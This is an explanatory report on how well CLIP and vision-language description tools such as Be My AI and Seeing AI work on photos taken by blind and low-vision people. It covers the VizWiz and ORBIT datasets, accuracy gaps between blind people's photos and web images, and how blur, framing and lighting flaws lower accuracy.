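# How well automatic image description works on photos taken by blind people

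## How blind people use cameras and what describes their photos

Automatic image description software describes a picture in words, which a phone can read aloud. Blind and low-vision people use it to learn about things in front of them, such as a tin, a letter or an oven dial, by taking a photo and listening to the description. The software does worse on their photos than on the web images that developers mostly use to train and test it. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four AI models photos of household products that blind people had taken. The best model identified the product correctly in 98% of the clear photos. The best score on photos with blur, bad framing or another flaw was 75%, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

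A blind photographer, in what follows, is any blind or low-vision person who takes the photo that the software describes, whatever the purpose.

### Reasons for taking a photo

Blind people used VizWiz, a phone app released in May 2011, to take a photo, speak a question about it and wait for an answer. Their questions form a large record of what blind photographers want to know, and *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) turned them into a public dataset. Users asked whether a foundation contained sunscreen, whether it was sunny outside, what type of soup they were holding, when something expired, who a letter was for, and what temperature the oven was set to. The researchers paid sighted crowd workers to answer the questions again, but the workers could not answer the ones about the soup, the expiry date, the letter or the oven because the photos did not show enough.

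In March 2025, Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision adults in the United States. About two-thirds said they would mostly or always use AI alone to read a food label, identify toiletries, or find out what an unknown item in the house was. For medicine labels the share was 45%, although several of the tools warn against that use. But 55% leaned towards human help alone when looking for a particular product in a shop. Everyone in the sample already used an AI tool regularly, and more than four in five had a degree, so these figures don't describe blind people in general.

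People take all of these photos to learn something. They usually have no interest in the picture itself and may delete it a minute later.

When blind people take a photo to share, such as one of a friend at a party, they want to know whether the friend is in the frame and whether the picture is good enough to post. Google built Guided Frame, a Pixel camera feature, for this purpose. Google's *4 new AI-powered Pixel and Android accessibility updates*, from 2024, describes spoken prompts that tell users to tilt their face or pan the phone until the camera takes the selfie automatically. There is much less evidence on how well software describes photos taken to share, partly because researchers who publish blind people's photos remove the ones with faces.

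Blind people also come across other people's photos on news sites, in shop catalogues and on social media. Sighted people took most of these photos and chose them for publication. Description software does best on images of this kind, and this report uses them only as a standard of comparison.

### Alt text, captions and answers

Alt text is text attached to an image. A screen reader, the program that reads a phone's or computer's display aloud, speaks it in place of the image. A web page's author can write alt text, or software can generate it. A caption is a sentence or paragraph that describes an image, whether or not anyone attaches it to the file. An answer responds to a question about the image and can be a single word.

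Even when sighted people try to describe everything important in a blind person's photo, they leave out the detail that person wanted about two times in three. In *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*, Gurari, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had five crowd workers caption each VizWiz photo. For 24,842 user questions that could be answered from the photo, they searched all five captions for the most common answer and found it 33% of the time. Exact matching undercounts, especially for yes/no questions, where it succeeded only 1% of the time, because a caption that mentions a green shirt answers whether the shirt is green without containing the word "yes". A qualitative check raised the yes/no figure to 35% but left the overall figure at 32%. Users normally hear only one caption, which is less likely to contain the answer than a set of five.

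Chat-style tools ease this problem by letting users ask follow-up questions, but they do not remove it. In a University of Maryland study described in *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand* (Mirchandani, 2026), Be My AI, a widely used description tool, often gave blind users long answers instead of the specific information they needed.

### From human answerers to vision-language models

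For years, people did the describing. VizWiz, published in 2010 and released as an app the next year, sent each photo to paid crowd workers and could also send the user's question to their contacts through Facebook, Twitter or email. Be My Eyes, which started in 2015, connects a blind caller with a sighted volunteer by live video. Aira offers a similar service with trained interpreters, who also coach callers on how to angle the camera. Human help takes someone's time or money, an answer can take minutes, and a stranger sees whatever is in the picture.

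Many blind people first encountered automatic description on social media, where Facebook began generating alt text for photos in 2016. A year later Microsoft released Seeing AI, a free app that reads text, recognises products by their barcodes and describes scenes, using a separate recogniser for each task. The larger change came in 2023, when Be My Eyes added Be My AI, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 is a vision-language model, which means it takes images and text as input and writes text. A single model of this kind can read a label, describe a room and answer questions about both.

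In the 2025 survey by Garg and colleagues, 66 of the 86 respondents used Be My AI to identify products and 60 used Seeing AI. Forty-four used the captioning in their screen reader, 33 used ChatGPT and 25 used Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which have a camera in the frame. Half of the respondents still called a remote human interpreter at least once a week. More than half would mostly or always choose AI alone when personal privacy mattered most, often because they were embarrassed to discuss something with a person. But 47% leaned towards a human when their main concern was the privacy of their data.

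Google launched Guided Vision, a mode of its Gemini Live voice assistant for blind and low-vision users of Android phones, on 1 October 2026. It describes the live camera view, answers questions and tells the user how to move the phone, but users should not rely on it for navigation or for detecting obstacles, according to Keverenge's *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (2026). That month the feature was still "rolling out slowly over time", according to a Google help page quoted in Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026). Gemini also works inside TalkBack, Android's screen reader, where it describes images that lack alt text and, since 2025, answers questions about them, according to Google's *New AI and accessibility updates across Android, Chrome and more*. Google's separate Lookout app identifies nearby objects and helps with chores such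 as sorting mail.

In May, Apple (2026) announced that VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader, would give fuller descriptions of photographs, scanned bills and other images, and would let users press a button and ask about the camera view. The features were due later that year, according to MacRumors' *Apple Previews New Accessibility Features Powered by Apple Intelligence* (2026).

Human services still exist, and some now also use AI. In *Introducing Project Astra*, Aira invites blind users to test an AI interpreter in the app they already use to reach people. In August, Be My Eyes (2026) added the phone company Tracfone to a directory of firms whose trained specialists help customers by live video. Small developers build on the same AI technology. Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz (2026), in *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world*, found thousands of people in 140 countries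 using ScribeMe, an app for phones and Meta glasses. The developer's 16-year-old sister, who went blind five years ago, wore the glasses on safari in Kenya, and the app gave her a running commentary on the animals and how far away they were.

A company can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Be My AI may perform differently in 2026 than it did in 2023, so a measurement of its performance means little without the model and the date.

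### How a model gets from a photo to words

Many of the measurements concern CLIP, a model that OpenAI first released in 2021. CLIP scores how well a text matches an image, but it does not write text. Developers have built it into many other systems.

CLIP consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into a list of several hundred numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained the pair on about 400 million images from the web and the text that accompanied them. Each training step took a large batch of images and texts and adjusted the networks so that each image's list moved closer to the list for its own text and away from the lists for all the other texts in the batch. The score *s* measures this closeness as the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

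To recognise an object, a developer writes a short text for each candidate, such as "a photo of tinned peaches" and "a photo of tinned pears". CLIP scores the photo against each text, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*(candidate *k*) = exp(100 · *s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(100 · *s*ⱼ)

The factor of 100 is roughly what the released models learned in training, and it turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. Suppose the peaches score 0.29 and the pears 0.27. The formula then gives peaches a probability of 88% and pears 12%. The probabilities always add up to 100% over the list, so if the tin holds apricots and apricots aren't on the list, CLIP will still give one of the wrong fruits the highest probability, perhaps by a wide margin.

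In this approach, called zero-shot, the model recognises an object from its name alone, with no example images supplied for the task. The object may still have appeared in the model's training data. CLIP's 400 million training images may include thousands of tins of peaches but very few Braille displays.

A vision-language model goes further and produces sentences. OpenAI and Google do not publish the full design of theirs, but open models show a common pattern:

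1. An image encoder cuts the photo into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers. A widely used version of CLIP takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 576 squares. Molmo 72B, one of the four models that Garg and colleagues tested, uses CLIP for this step.
2. A smaller network converts those lists into the format that a language model uses for words.
3. The language model receives the converted image along with the user's question. It calculates a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come first in the reply, and picks a likely one.
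4. It adds that word to its input and calculates again, until the reply is complete.

In the third step, the model combines the picture with what it learned from text about which words tend to follow which. It relies mostly on the picture when a photo of a label is sharp, and more on those word patterns when the photo is blurred. Some word always has the highest probability, so the model can give a fluent and specific reply to a photo that shows almost nothing, unless the developer has trained it to decline.

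### Where the test photos come from

Most of the evidence on blind photographers rests on two public collections, and both have gaps that bear on how far the results reach.

VizWiz-Captions, a dataset Gurari and colleagues released in 2020, contains 39,181 photos from users of the VizWiz app. In the four years after its release in 2011, the app collected 72,205 photos with questions from 11,045 users. About two-thirds of these entries came from people who agreed to share them anonymously. Before the first data release, Gurari and colleagues removed 31% of the shared entries. Half of those removed lacked a usable question. Most of the others were removed for privacy because they showed any part of a face, addressed mail, financial statements or prescriptions. The researchers also removed 578 poor-quality photos because someone might sharpen them and recover private details. VizWiz-Captions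 later included photos without questions, which make up 16% of the dataset, but it also excluded images with private content.

Each photo has five captions written by workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The instructions asked for at least eight words and for "all parts of the image that may be important" to a blind person. Workers were told not to mention blur or other flaws, but they could mark a photo as too poor to recognise, and for 9% of the photos a majority did. They were also told to summarise any text rather than copy it in full. This matters because 63% of the photos contain text, which is often what the photographer wanted. When Garg and colleagues tried to use these captions to check product names, they found that only some captions identified the product correctly, and they had to relabel the products themselves.

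The VizWiz photos also date from May 2011 to 2015, so even the newest are more than ten years old. Phone cameras have since improved, packaging has changed, and the people who sent these photos expected a human to look at them. Someone using Guided Vision in 2026, with spoken instructions to tilt the phone down, may well take different pictures. The share of blurred photos in VizWiz is therefore not a reliable estimate of today's rate.

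The other collection, *ORBIT* (Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021), has the narrower purpose of testing teachable recognisers, which are apps that learn to recognise a user's own belongings from photos or videos the user takes. Blind and low-vision people filmed their things on their own phones, in the UK from June to August 2020 and in several countries from November 2020 to January 2021. They filmed keys, remote controls, wallets, guide canes, Braille readers, a toddler's cup and a tambourine. The researchers chose video because a moving camera is more likely to catch the object in at least some frames.

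Each object appears in two kinds of video. For a clean video, the owner put the object alone on a bare surface, kept one hand beside it as an anchor, brought the phone close and drew it slowly back towards the body, then turned the object and repeated. For a clutter video, the owner filmed the object among other things. In the first round of filming, owners arranged at least five other items around it; in the second, they filmed it where it would normally be. After the researchers dropped objects with too few videos, 3,822 videos of 486 objects from 77 people remained, 2,996 clean and 826 clutter. Twelve people had contributed only one object, which is too few to test telling objects apart, so the researchers merged contributors until each "user" had at least three objects, which left 67 users in the benchmark.

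ORBIT required an iPhone and a stable internet connection, and most participants came through charities for blind people in the UK, Canada, the United States and Australia. The selection of videos matters more, because a team member watched every one and asked the owner to film again if the object was missing. In the remaining clutter videos, the object is in view about 95% of the time. The frames are still often blurred, badly lit or half covered by a hand, but the common mistake of pointing the phone at the wrong spot and missing the object has largely been filtered out. ORBIT also has object names but no captions, so a score on it measures whether a model can pick out someone's wallet from that person's other things, not whether a description of the wallet would be useful.

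## What a quality-of-service gap is and how it is measured

A description app has a quality-of-service gap if it works less well for one group of users than for another. For example, it might correctly name a tin of soup nine times in ten when a sighted person takes the photo, but only six times in ten when a blind person does. Such a gap can arise without anyone intending it. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to a toolkit for testing AI systems, defines unfairness by its effect on people, whether the cause was prejudice, too little data about a group or something in the software.

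Researchers distinguish quality-of-service harms from representational and allocative harms. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms*, reviewed 172 pieces of computing research and listed the three as separate themes. A representational harm is a demeaning or stereotyped depiction, such as a caption that calls a man with a guide cane helpless, even if it names every object in the picture correctly. An allocative harm is the denial of an opportunity or resource, for instance when an employer's software marks down blind applicants. An app that mistakes soup for beans causes a quality-of-service harm because it gives the blind customer a worse product.

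The line between quality-of-service harms and allocation harms is less clear for description tools than for most software, because they supply information, and Fairlearn counts withholding information as an allocation harm. A tool might refuse to read prescription labels for any user, but a sighted person can read the label without it. Fairlearn accepts that one failure can cause several harms at once, so the choice of category matters little. The measurements that follow cover accuracy, which is easier to count than withheld information.

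### Reporting accuracy by group

Developers often report a single accuracy figure for a whole test set, which can hide a gap between groups. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) imagine a test with 90 items from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A item right and every B item wrong scores 90%. Disaggregated evaluation calculates accuracy for each group separately, here 100% and 0%. The gap is the difference between the two, in percentage points.

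Poor accuracy on blind people's photos would barely lower an overall score if those photos were a small share of the test set. For example, if they made up 1% of the set and accuracy on them was 15 points lower than on the other photos, the overall score would fall by 0.15 points.

Reporting accuracy by group requires knowing each photographer's group, but web datasets don't record whether the photographer could see. Researchers therefore infer the group from the dataset. They treat photos in VizWiz and ORBIT as blind people's, and photos in collections from the photo-sharing site Flickr as sighted people's. That is probably right for nearly all of the Flickr images, but the collections also differ in many other ways, which complicates the comparison.

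Barocas and colleagues separate evaluations that explore a possible gap from evaluations that confirm one. A confirmatory evaluation must account for every other factor that can affect accuracy, which is hard. They regard most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory, and nearly all of the work on blind people's photos is exploratory too.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

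*Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) compares CLIP's accuracy on blind people's photos with its accuracy on web images. It also compares flawed photos with flawless ones, and disability objects, such as guide canes, with other objects. Each comparison produces a difference in percentage points, but these differences are not estimates of the same quantity.

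| Comparison | What stays the same | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Blind people's photos and web images | The model and the form of the test | Who took the photo, what it shows, its flaws, its label, its age and how researchers selected it |
| Flawed and flawless photos, all by blind people | The group of photographers, the app and the list of labels | The flaw and the subject, since some things are harder to photograph than others; several flaws in one photo |
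| Disability objects and other objects, all filmed by blind people | The group of people filming and their instructions | How often the object occurs in training data, how distinctive it looks and what people call it |

Only the comparison with web images involves sighted photographers. The 2026 product study by Garg and colleagues compared blind people's clear photos with their flawed ones. All 1,859 photos came from VizWiz, according to a summary by the website A11y Paradise. The result is good evidence that flaws affect accuracy, but it does not show how accurate the same models would be on sighted people's photos of the same products.

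The groups of clean and flawed photos used to measure a gap can overlap. Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020), in *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, collected labels for six kinds of flaw on 39,181 photos by blind people. Bafghi and Gurari (2023), in *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, used such labels to test 100 image classifiers and found that the classifiers struggle with flawed photos. Five workers had judged each photo. A photo counted as clean if at least two of them saw no flaw, and as corrupted if at least two reported the same flaw, so it could count as both. Of the 7,147 photos with labels, 3,949 were clean and 5,193 were corrupted, so at least 1,995 were in both groups. This overlap makes the measured difference between the groups smaller than it would be with a strict division.

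The comparison between disability objects and other objects is better controlled in one respect, because the same group of blind people filmed both. Massiceti and colleagues found that CLIP recognised disability objects in 41.8% of clean frames and other objects in 58.9%. The harm falls mainly on blind people because they are the ones who own objects such as Braille displays, though a sighted person who filmed a Braille display would presumably have the same problem.

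### CLIP on four datasets

The comparison with web images comes closest to measuring the gap directly. Massiceti and colleagues presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024. They tested 25 versions of CLIP, some released by OpenAI and others trained by open projects on their own data. The versions differ in size, and their training sets range from 1.4 million to 3.8 billion image-text pairs.

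Two of the test datasets, ORBIT and VizWiz-Classification, came from blind people. Bafghi and Gurari made VizWiz-Classification by labelling 8,900 VizWiz photos with 200 categories from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled web images. The two web datasets, MS-COCO and Open Images, consist of Flickr photos. MS-COCO has 80 categories of common things, including animals, vehicles, furniture and food, while Open Images has about 20,600 categories.

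It is much easier to pick the right name from 80 than from 20,600, so raw accuracy on the four datasets would not be comparable. Massiceti and colleagues dealt with this by breaking each dataset into small tasks of equal size. One task on ORBIT would go as follows, with 20 labels and 100 images of each, the sizes they give for their test of disability objects:

1. Draw 20 labels at random from ORBIT's list. Suppose they include "tv remote control", "toddler cup", "door keys" and "white cane".
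2. Draw 100 images for each label, 2,000 in all.
3. Have CLIP score each image against all 20 labels. A frame that shows the remote control counts as correct only if "tv remote control" gets a higher score than the other 19 labels. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.
4. Work out the share of correct answers, draw another 20 labels and start again. Then run the same number of tasks, of the same size, on each of the other datasets.

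The full test used 80,000 to 100,000 images per dataset. Across the 25 versions, accuracy averaged 15.0 percentage points lower on ORBIT and VizWiz than on MS-COCO and Open Images. The gap ranged from 6.7 points, for the largest design, trained on about two billion pairs, to 22.8 points, for a small design trained on 14 million pairs.

The range is more informative than the average, because the average includes versions that a developer building an app would have had little reason to choose. At least seven of the 25 versions were trained on fewer than 100 million image-text pairs, whereas OpenAI's original CLIP was trained on about 400 million. The range suggests that larger and better trained versions have a smaller gap, and the researchers report the same general pattern. A gap in points should be read alongside the model's accuracy, because a model that guessed at random would have no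 gap.

### How much of the 15 points comes from the photographer

Equal-sized tasks remove the difference in the number of choices. They don't remove the difference in what the choices are.

ORBIT's labels are the clearest problem. The people who filmed the objects also named them, and the standard test used those names unchanged, including "p939411 white cane", "buckleys", "clickr", "apple wath" and "my tilly hat upside down". The labels in MS-COCO are everyday nouns. Some of CLIP's errors on ORBIT may therefore come from labels that would confuse a person, even with a good picture.

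The wrong answers may also be more similar to the right one in ORBIT than in MS-COCO. ORBIT's list contains "keys", "my keys", "set of keys", "house keys", "door keys" and "front door keys" as separate entries. For the test of disability objects, Massiceti and colleagues drew the wrong answers from different groups of similar objects. They describe no such rule for the 15-point test, so a single task could have required a choice between "my keys" and "house keys". A random draw from MS-COCO is more likely to require a choice between an animal and a vehicle.

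Both of these problems would make the gap look wider than the photos alone would, but the selection of photos makes it look narrower. Bafghi and Gurari kept a VizWiz photo only if at least two of its five human captions contained one of their category names, which leaves out most of the photos that people could not make sense of. The ORBIT team had owners film an object again if it was missing from the video. Barocas and colleagues describe a similar problem in face recognition. If a researcher tests face identification only on images in which software has already detected a face, the test will miss every failure of detection.

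The result is also less precise than the number of images suggests. Massiceti and colleagues took their MS-COCO images from a set of 5,000, so they must have used each one about 16 times on average to reach 80,000. VizWiz-Classification has only 8,900 photos. The narrow confidence intervals around the averages show that drawing more tasks from the same photos would change little, but not that a new set of photos from other blind people would also produce a 15-point gap.

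Massiceti and colleagues call their test a worst-case estimate of how CLIP would serve an app that used it without any adaptation. In one respect, real use could be harder than the test, because the correct answer was always on a short list, and a blind person with an unknown tin has no list. All 25 versions of CLIP did worse on two quite different collections of blind people's photos than on two standard web collections. This design can't show how much of the 15-point gap would remain if sighted people had photographed the same belongings, labelled with the same names.

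VizWiz-Classification allows part of a better test because its labels come from ImageNet, so a researcher can give a model the same category names for blind people's photos and for ImageNet's. The two sets of photos would still differ in more than their flaws. Bafghi and Gurari found that VizWiz photos within a category vary more than ImageNet's do.

### Captioning models in 2020

An earlier comparison, by Gurari and colleagues in 2020, used sentences instead of labels. They ran three captioning models that had been among the best on MS-COCO on 8,000 VizWiz photos. They then trained the same designs on 23,431 other VizWiz photos, once from scratch and once starting from the MS-COCO version. The scores use CIDEr, which measures how much a model's caption overlaps with the reference captions and gives more weight to unusual phrases. CIDEr scores are not percentages.

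| Captioning model | Trained on MS-COCO only | Trained on VizWiz only | Trained on MS-COCO, then VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | 18.9 | 49.7 | 48.2 |
| SGAE | 20.2 | 52.4 | 61.2 |
| AoANet | 19.4 | 60.5 | 57.6 |

Training on VizWiz doubled or tripled the models' scores. Training on MS-COCO first helped one model and slightly hurt the other two, although MS-COCO is roughly ten times as large as VizWiz. The two collections also differ in vocabulary, with only 54.4% overlap between their lists of the 3,000 most common caption words. Even after training on VizWiz, the models scored well below what the same designs achieved on MS-COCO.

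A model trained on VizWiz captions also learns how VizWiz workers write, which raises its CIDEr score, so the rise from 20 to 61 does not mean that it recognizes what is in a photo three times as well. None of the three models had a component for reading text, yet after VizWiz training all of them scored higher on photos with text than on photos without it. Gurari and colleagues suspect that captions for photos with text follow a few simple patterns, such as "a box of" something on something else. A model can learn these patterns without being able to read the text.

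Scores also fell as photos got harder for people to caption. The researchers called a photo easy if all five workers captioned it, medium if one or two marked it as too poor, and difficult if three or four did. SGAE, the highest-scoring model, got 65.8 on the easy photos, 55.8 on the medium ones and 42.7 on the difficult ones. The other two models' scores also fell from easy to medium to difficult.

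Part of that decline comes from the scoring. The researchers left out the "too poor" responses when scoring the models, so a difficult photo had at most two reference captions, while an easy one could have five. With fewer captions to match, a model's wording is less likely to appear in any of them. BLEU-1, a cruder score based on shared single words, is especially sensitive to this. For SGAE, it fell by half between the easy and difficult photos, while CIDEr fell by about a third. Poor photos were surely harder for the models, but these figures can't show how much harder.

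The three models from 2020 are much weaker than the vision-language models that have replaced them in today's products. The experiment still matters because it was an early sign that high scores on web images did not carry over to blind people's photos.

### The same objects, photographed by both groups

Speech recognition research offers a cleaner design to copy. Barocas and colleagues describe a test in which five commercial systems made more errors with Black speakers than with white speakers. Both groups spoke the same words, so the researchers could be fairly sure that the difference came from how the systems processed the sound, not from what people chose to say. An equivalent test for photos would have a few dozen blind people and a few dozen sighted people photograph the same tins, letters and remote controls, with the same phones in the same rooms.

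*TEgO* (2019), a dataset from the University of Maryland's *Teachable Interfaces* project, comes closest. A blind person and a sighted person each photographed the same 19 objects with a smartphone. Unlike the larger comparisons, this holds the subject fixed. But with one person in each group, any difference might come from their individual habits rather than their sight. Each person also took photos both to train and to test their own recogniser. If each recogniser is tested only on its owner's photos, a low score could come from poor training photos, poor test photos or both. Training on one person's photos and testing on the other's could separate these causes.

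Newer models have been tested on blind people's photos, but without a matching set from sighted people. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open vision-language models, all released in 2024. Their captions for 500 VizWiz photos scored from 70.9 to 81.0 on a metric that uses CLIP to measure how well a caption matches the photo and the reference captions. When the models answered blind users' questions about their photos, accuracy ranged from 40.2% to 75.6%. The two most accurate models, PaliGemma and MiniCPM-V-2.6, had VizWiz questions in their training data.

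Those figures rank the models against each other. They can't be compared with CLIP's 15-point gap, because the task and scoring are different and there is no web score to subtract. Using CLIP as the judge is also somewhat circular, since CLIP itself handles these photos less well. The 2026 product study tested stronger models but has the same limitation. It is quite possible that the gap with web images has narrowed since the CLIP versions of 2021 to 2023, but neither study measured it.

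### If a model fails equally on equally blurred photos

Suppose a model is right about 90% of sharp photos and 50% of blurred ones, whoever took them. Suppose also that 10% of sighted people's photos are blurred and 40% of blind people's are. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any photo flaw:

accuracy for a group = (share sharp × accuracy on sharp) + (share blurred × accuracy on blurred)

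Suppose a model correctly describes 90% of clear photos and 50% of blurred ones, whoever took them. If 90% of sighted people's photos are clear and 60% of blind people's are, the model's accuracy is 86% for sighted people (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50%) and 74% for blind people (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50%). The question is whether this 12-point difference counts as a gap between users, given that the model treats equally blurred photos alike.

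One answer is no, because the model's problem is with blur, and a sighted person with shaky hands would get the same results. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) gives this view a mathematical basis for yes/no predictions. In one case it studies, as in the blur example, the link between the input and the right answer is the same in both groups, but the groups supply a different mix of inputs. Even the best possible model will then usually have a different average accuracy for each group. The paper concludes that equal accuracy is an unreliable measure of fairness and recommends also comparing the groups after adjusting for the difference in their inputs. If the sighted people's photos in the example are reweighted so that 40% are blurred, their accuracy is also 74%, and the gap disappears.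 A developer who cared only about equal scores could also get them by making the app worse for sighted people, without improving it for anyone.

The other answer is yes, because blind users get more wrong descriptions and bear the consequences. That is enough under Fairlearn's definition, which doesn't consider the cause. Barocas and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a face recognition system performs worse for some genders because it handles certain hairstyles badly. They consider it reasonable to attribute the difference to gender, since the link between gender and hairstyle is real and not an accident of the data, although ignoring hairstyle makes the cause harder to find. The link between blindness and blur is at least as real, because a person who can't see the preview can't check it for blur and retake the photo.

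In this report, a gap means the difference found by the plain comparison, which is better for deciding whether blind people get a worse service. The adjusted comparison is still needed to find out what to fix, but it requires photos that are equally difficult, which is hard to achieve. Barocas and colleagues note that poor light harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so the same flaw may not affect two groups equally. A blind person's blurred photo may also be rotated or have half the label out of frame. Pfohl and colleagues warn that when a dataset is a biased selection, both comparisons can mislead unless the researcher makes explicit assumptions about how the selection worked. VizWiz and ORBIT are both biased selections.

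The example also assumes that no one could do better than 50% on blurred photos. Human performance can be used to check this, since the workers who captioned VizWiz could make out most of its photos. If people could identify the object in 80% of the blurred photos, a model that matched them and stayed at 90% on sharp photos would score 86% for blind users and 89% for sighted ones. The gap would shrink from 12 points to 3 with the same photos. Removing the last 3 points would require either a model that reads blurred photos better than people do or help for blind users in taking sharper ones.

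## Blur, framing, rotation and light

About half of the photos in VizWiz-Captions have at least one flaw that sighted people notice. To get this figure, Chiu and colleagues gave the five workers who captioned each photo a list of flaws and asked them to tick any they saw. A flaw counted if at least two workers ticked it.

| Flaw | What the workers looked for | Share of all photos | Share of photos with this flaw that were unrecognisable |
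|---|---|---|---|
| Bad framing | Part of something necessary is outside the picture | 55.6% | about 19% |
| Blur | The picture is blurry | 41.0% | about 26% |
| Rotation | The viewer has to turn the picture to see it properly | 17.5% | 8.3% |
| Too dark | There is too little light | 5.6% | just over 40% |
| Too bright | There is too much light | 5.3% | just over 40% |
| Obstruction | A finger over the lens, or another unintended object, hides part of the scene | 3.6% | just over 40% |

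A photo counted as unrecognisable if at least two workers said its problems were too severe for them to tell what it showed. The last column's figures for blur and framing follow from the paper's finding that 71.0% of the unrecognisable photos were blurry and 71.2% had bad framing.

More photos had bad framing (55.6%) than had any flaw (51.6%), because the two-vote rule allows a photo to count as both flawless and badly framed. Framing probably divides people more than blur does because the workers had to guess what needed to be in the photo. A photo that cuts off the bottom of a tin is fine for someone who wants to know what the tin contains, but not for someone who wants the expiry date stamped near the base.

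Poor light and obstruction are rare but do the most damage. Rotation does the least damage for human viewers, who can tilt their heads, and the workers also had a tool for rotating the picture. A model has to use the picture in the orientation it receives, unless the app rotates it first.

Flaws also tend to occur together. For each pair of flaws, A and B, Chiu and colleagues calculated

*I*(A, B) = [*P*(B given A) − *P*(B given no A)] / *P*(B)

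which is above zero when B is more common in photos that have A. Nearly every pair came out above zero, even "too bright" and "too dark", at 0.73. That means about 9% of the overexposed photos were also too dark, compared with 5% of the others. The researchers were surprised, but when they looked through the photos they found some that really did have both problems.

### Photos that people could not make out

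Most annotators judged 9% of VizWiz-Captions photos too poor to describe, and a minority rejected a further 22.6%. Gurari and colleagues report that all five workers rejected 2.2% of the photos, four rejected 3.1%, three rejected 3.6%, two rejected 5.9% and one rejected 16.7%. No one rejected the remaining 68.5%. Chiu and colleagues classed 14.8% of the same photos as unrecognisable because they required only two votes.

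Photos that only one worker rejected are hard to interpret. Four other people captioned each of them, so the content was probably visible. Rejecting a photo also took less effort than describing it, because one click filled in the text, and both paid 13 cents. Even among photos that counted as flawless, 3.9% also counted as unrecognisable.

A photo can be recognisable and still not show what the user wants to know. Chiu and colleagues found that 28.7% of VizWiz users' questions could not be answered from the photo. About three in ten of those unanswerable questions came with an unrecognisable photo. In most of the other cases, people could recognise the subject, but the photo did not show the answer.

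Photos of medicine packages are an extreme case. Davis, Xie and Gurari examined 265 such photos from VizWiz in *Challenges for Blind and Vision Impaired Users* (2019) and found only 46% legible. In their longer paper, *Quality of images showing medication packaging from individuals with vision impairments* (2020), they found that just 5% contained enough information to answer the user's question with certainty. The background was reasonably uncluttered in 40% of the photos. Besides poor legibility, the main problems were key information missing from the picture and uncertainty about what the user wanted to know.

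The 5% figure needs some care because 134 of the 265 photos came without a question. But the difference between 46% and 5% is so large that sharper photos alone would not have solved the problem. A package often has the drug's name on one side and the dose or expiry date on another, so one photo may not be enough, however good it is. The study shows how little information a model would have had, but it did not test any model.

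### How much each flaw costs CLIP

Because flaws occur together, comparing blurry photos with sharp ones would count some of the harm done by bad light or rotation as harm done by blur. For each of their 25 versions of CLIP, Massiceti and colleagues therefore used logistic regression to estimate how much the probability of a correct answer changed when one flaw was present and everything else stayed the same. They did this for frames from ORBIT's clean videos and for the photos in VizWiz-Classification. The table gives the average change in accuracy across the versions, in percentage points.

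| Flaw | ORBIT | VizWiz-Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | −11 | −1 |
| Rotation or unusual viewpoint | −9 | −8 |
| Obstruction | −9 | −14 |
| Too dark or too bright | −23 | −8 |
| Bad framing | accuracy rose | accuracy fell |

Bad framing appeared to help in ORBIT because the owners were told to start filming with the phone close to the object. In the first frames, the object often extended past the edges of the picture, which counted as bad framing, but it was also large and easy to recognise. The regression did not include distance, so the benefit of being close appeared as a benefit of bad framing. VizWiz users were not given these instructions, and bad framing lowered CLIP's accuracy on their photos.

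How the researchers chose the images may also explain why blur made a difference of 11 points in ORBIT but only 1 point in VizWiz. VizWiz-Classification probably left out the blurriest photos, while ORBIT kept many blurry frames. The 1-point difference is therefore weak evidence that blur hardly matters for blind photographers.

 

More training data did not reliably make CLIP robust to these flaws. The versions trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image-text pairs, still lost 3 to 12 points to rotation and 8 to 19 points to obstruction.

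Multiplying the drop in accuracy from each flaw by how common the flaw is gives a rough estimate of how much flaws contribute to CLIP's overall gap. Using the VizWiz accuracy drops and the frequencies from Chiu and colleagues, rotation lowers average accuracy by about 1.4 points, poor light by 0.9, obstruction by 0.5 and blur by 0.4. Together they account for about 3 points, excluding framing. The estimate is probably low, since the worst photos are missing from VizWiz-Classification. Even so, other factors could explain part of the 15-point gap, such as which objects the photos show and what people call them.

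Massiceti and colleagues say that the point losses from several flaws in one photo add up, so a rotated VizWiz photo with a finger over part of the scene would lose 8 + 14 = 22 points. But their regression had no term for two flaws occurring together, so it could not show whether the combined loss was smaller or larger than the sum. A later test of vision-language models included such terms.

### Four models on 1,859 product photos

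Garg and colleagues built that test from the 23,431 training photos in VizWiz-Captions. They kept the 14,398 photos that contained text and had captions from at least three of the five workers. They then selected a clear group of photos in which at least four workers had seen no flaw, and a flawed group in which at least four had agreed on a flaw. Finally, they manually narrowed both groups to photos of a single packaged product, excluding things such as banknotes, books, clothes and computer screens.

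Each photo received a label giving the product, brand and variety. For one tin these were "kidney beans", "Great Value" and "light red". A second researcher checked every label, and the team dropped any photo whose product they could not identify. This reduced the flawed group from 1,696 photos to 1,130, which made a total of 1,859 with the 729 clear photos. Four researchers spent more than three months on the flawed photos alone.

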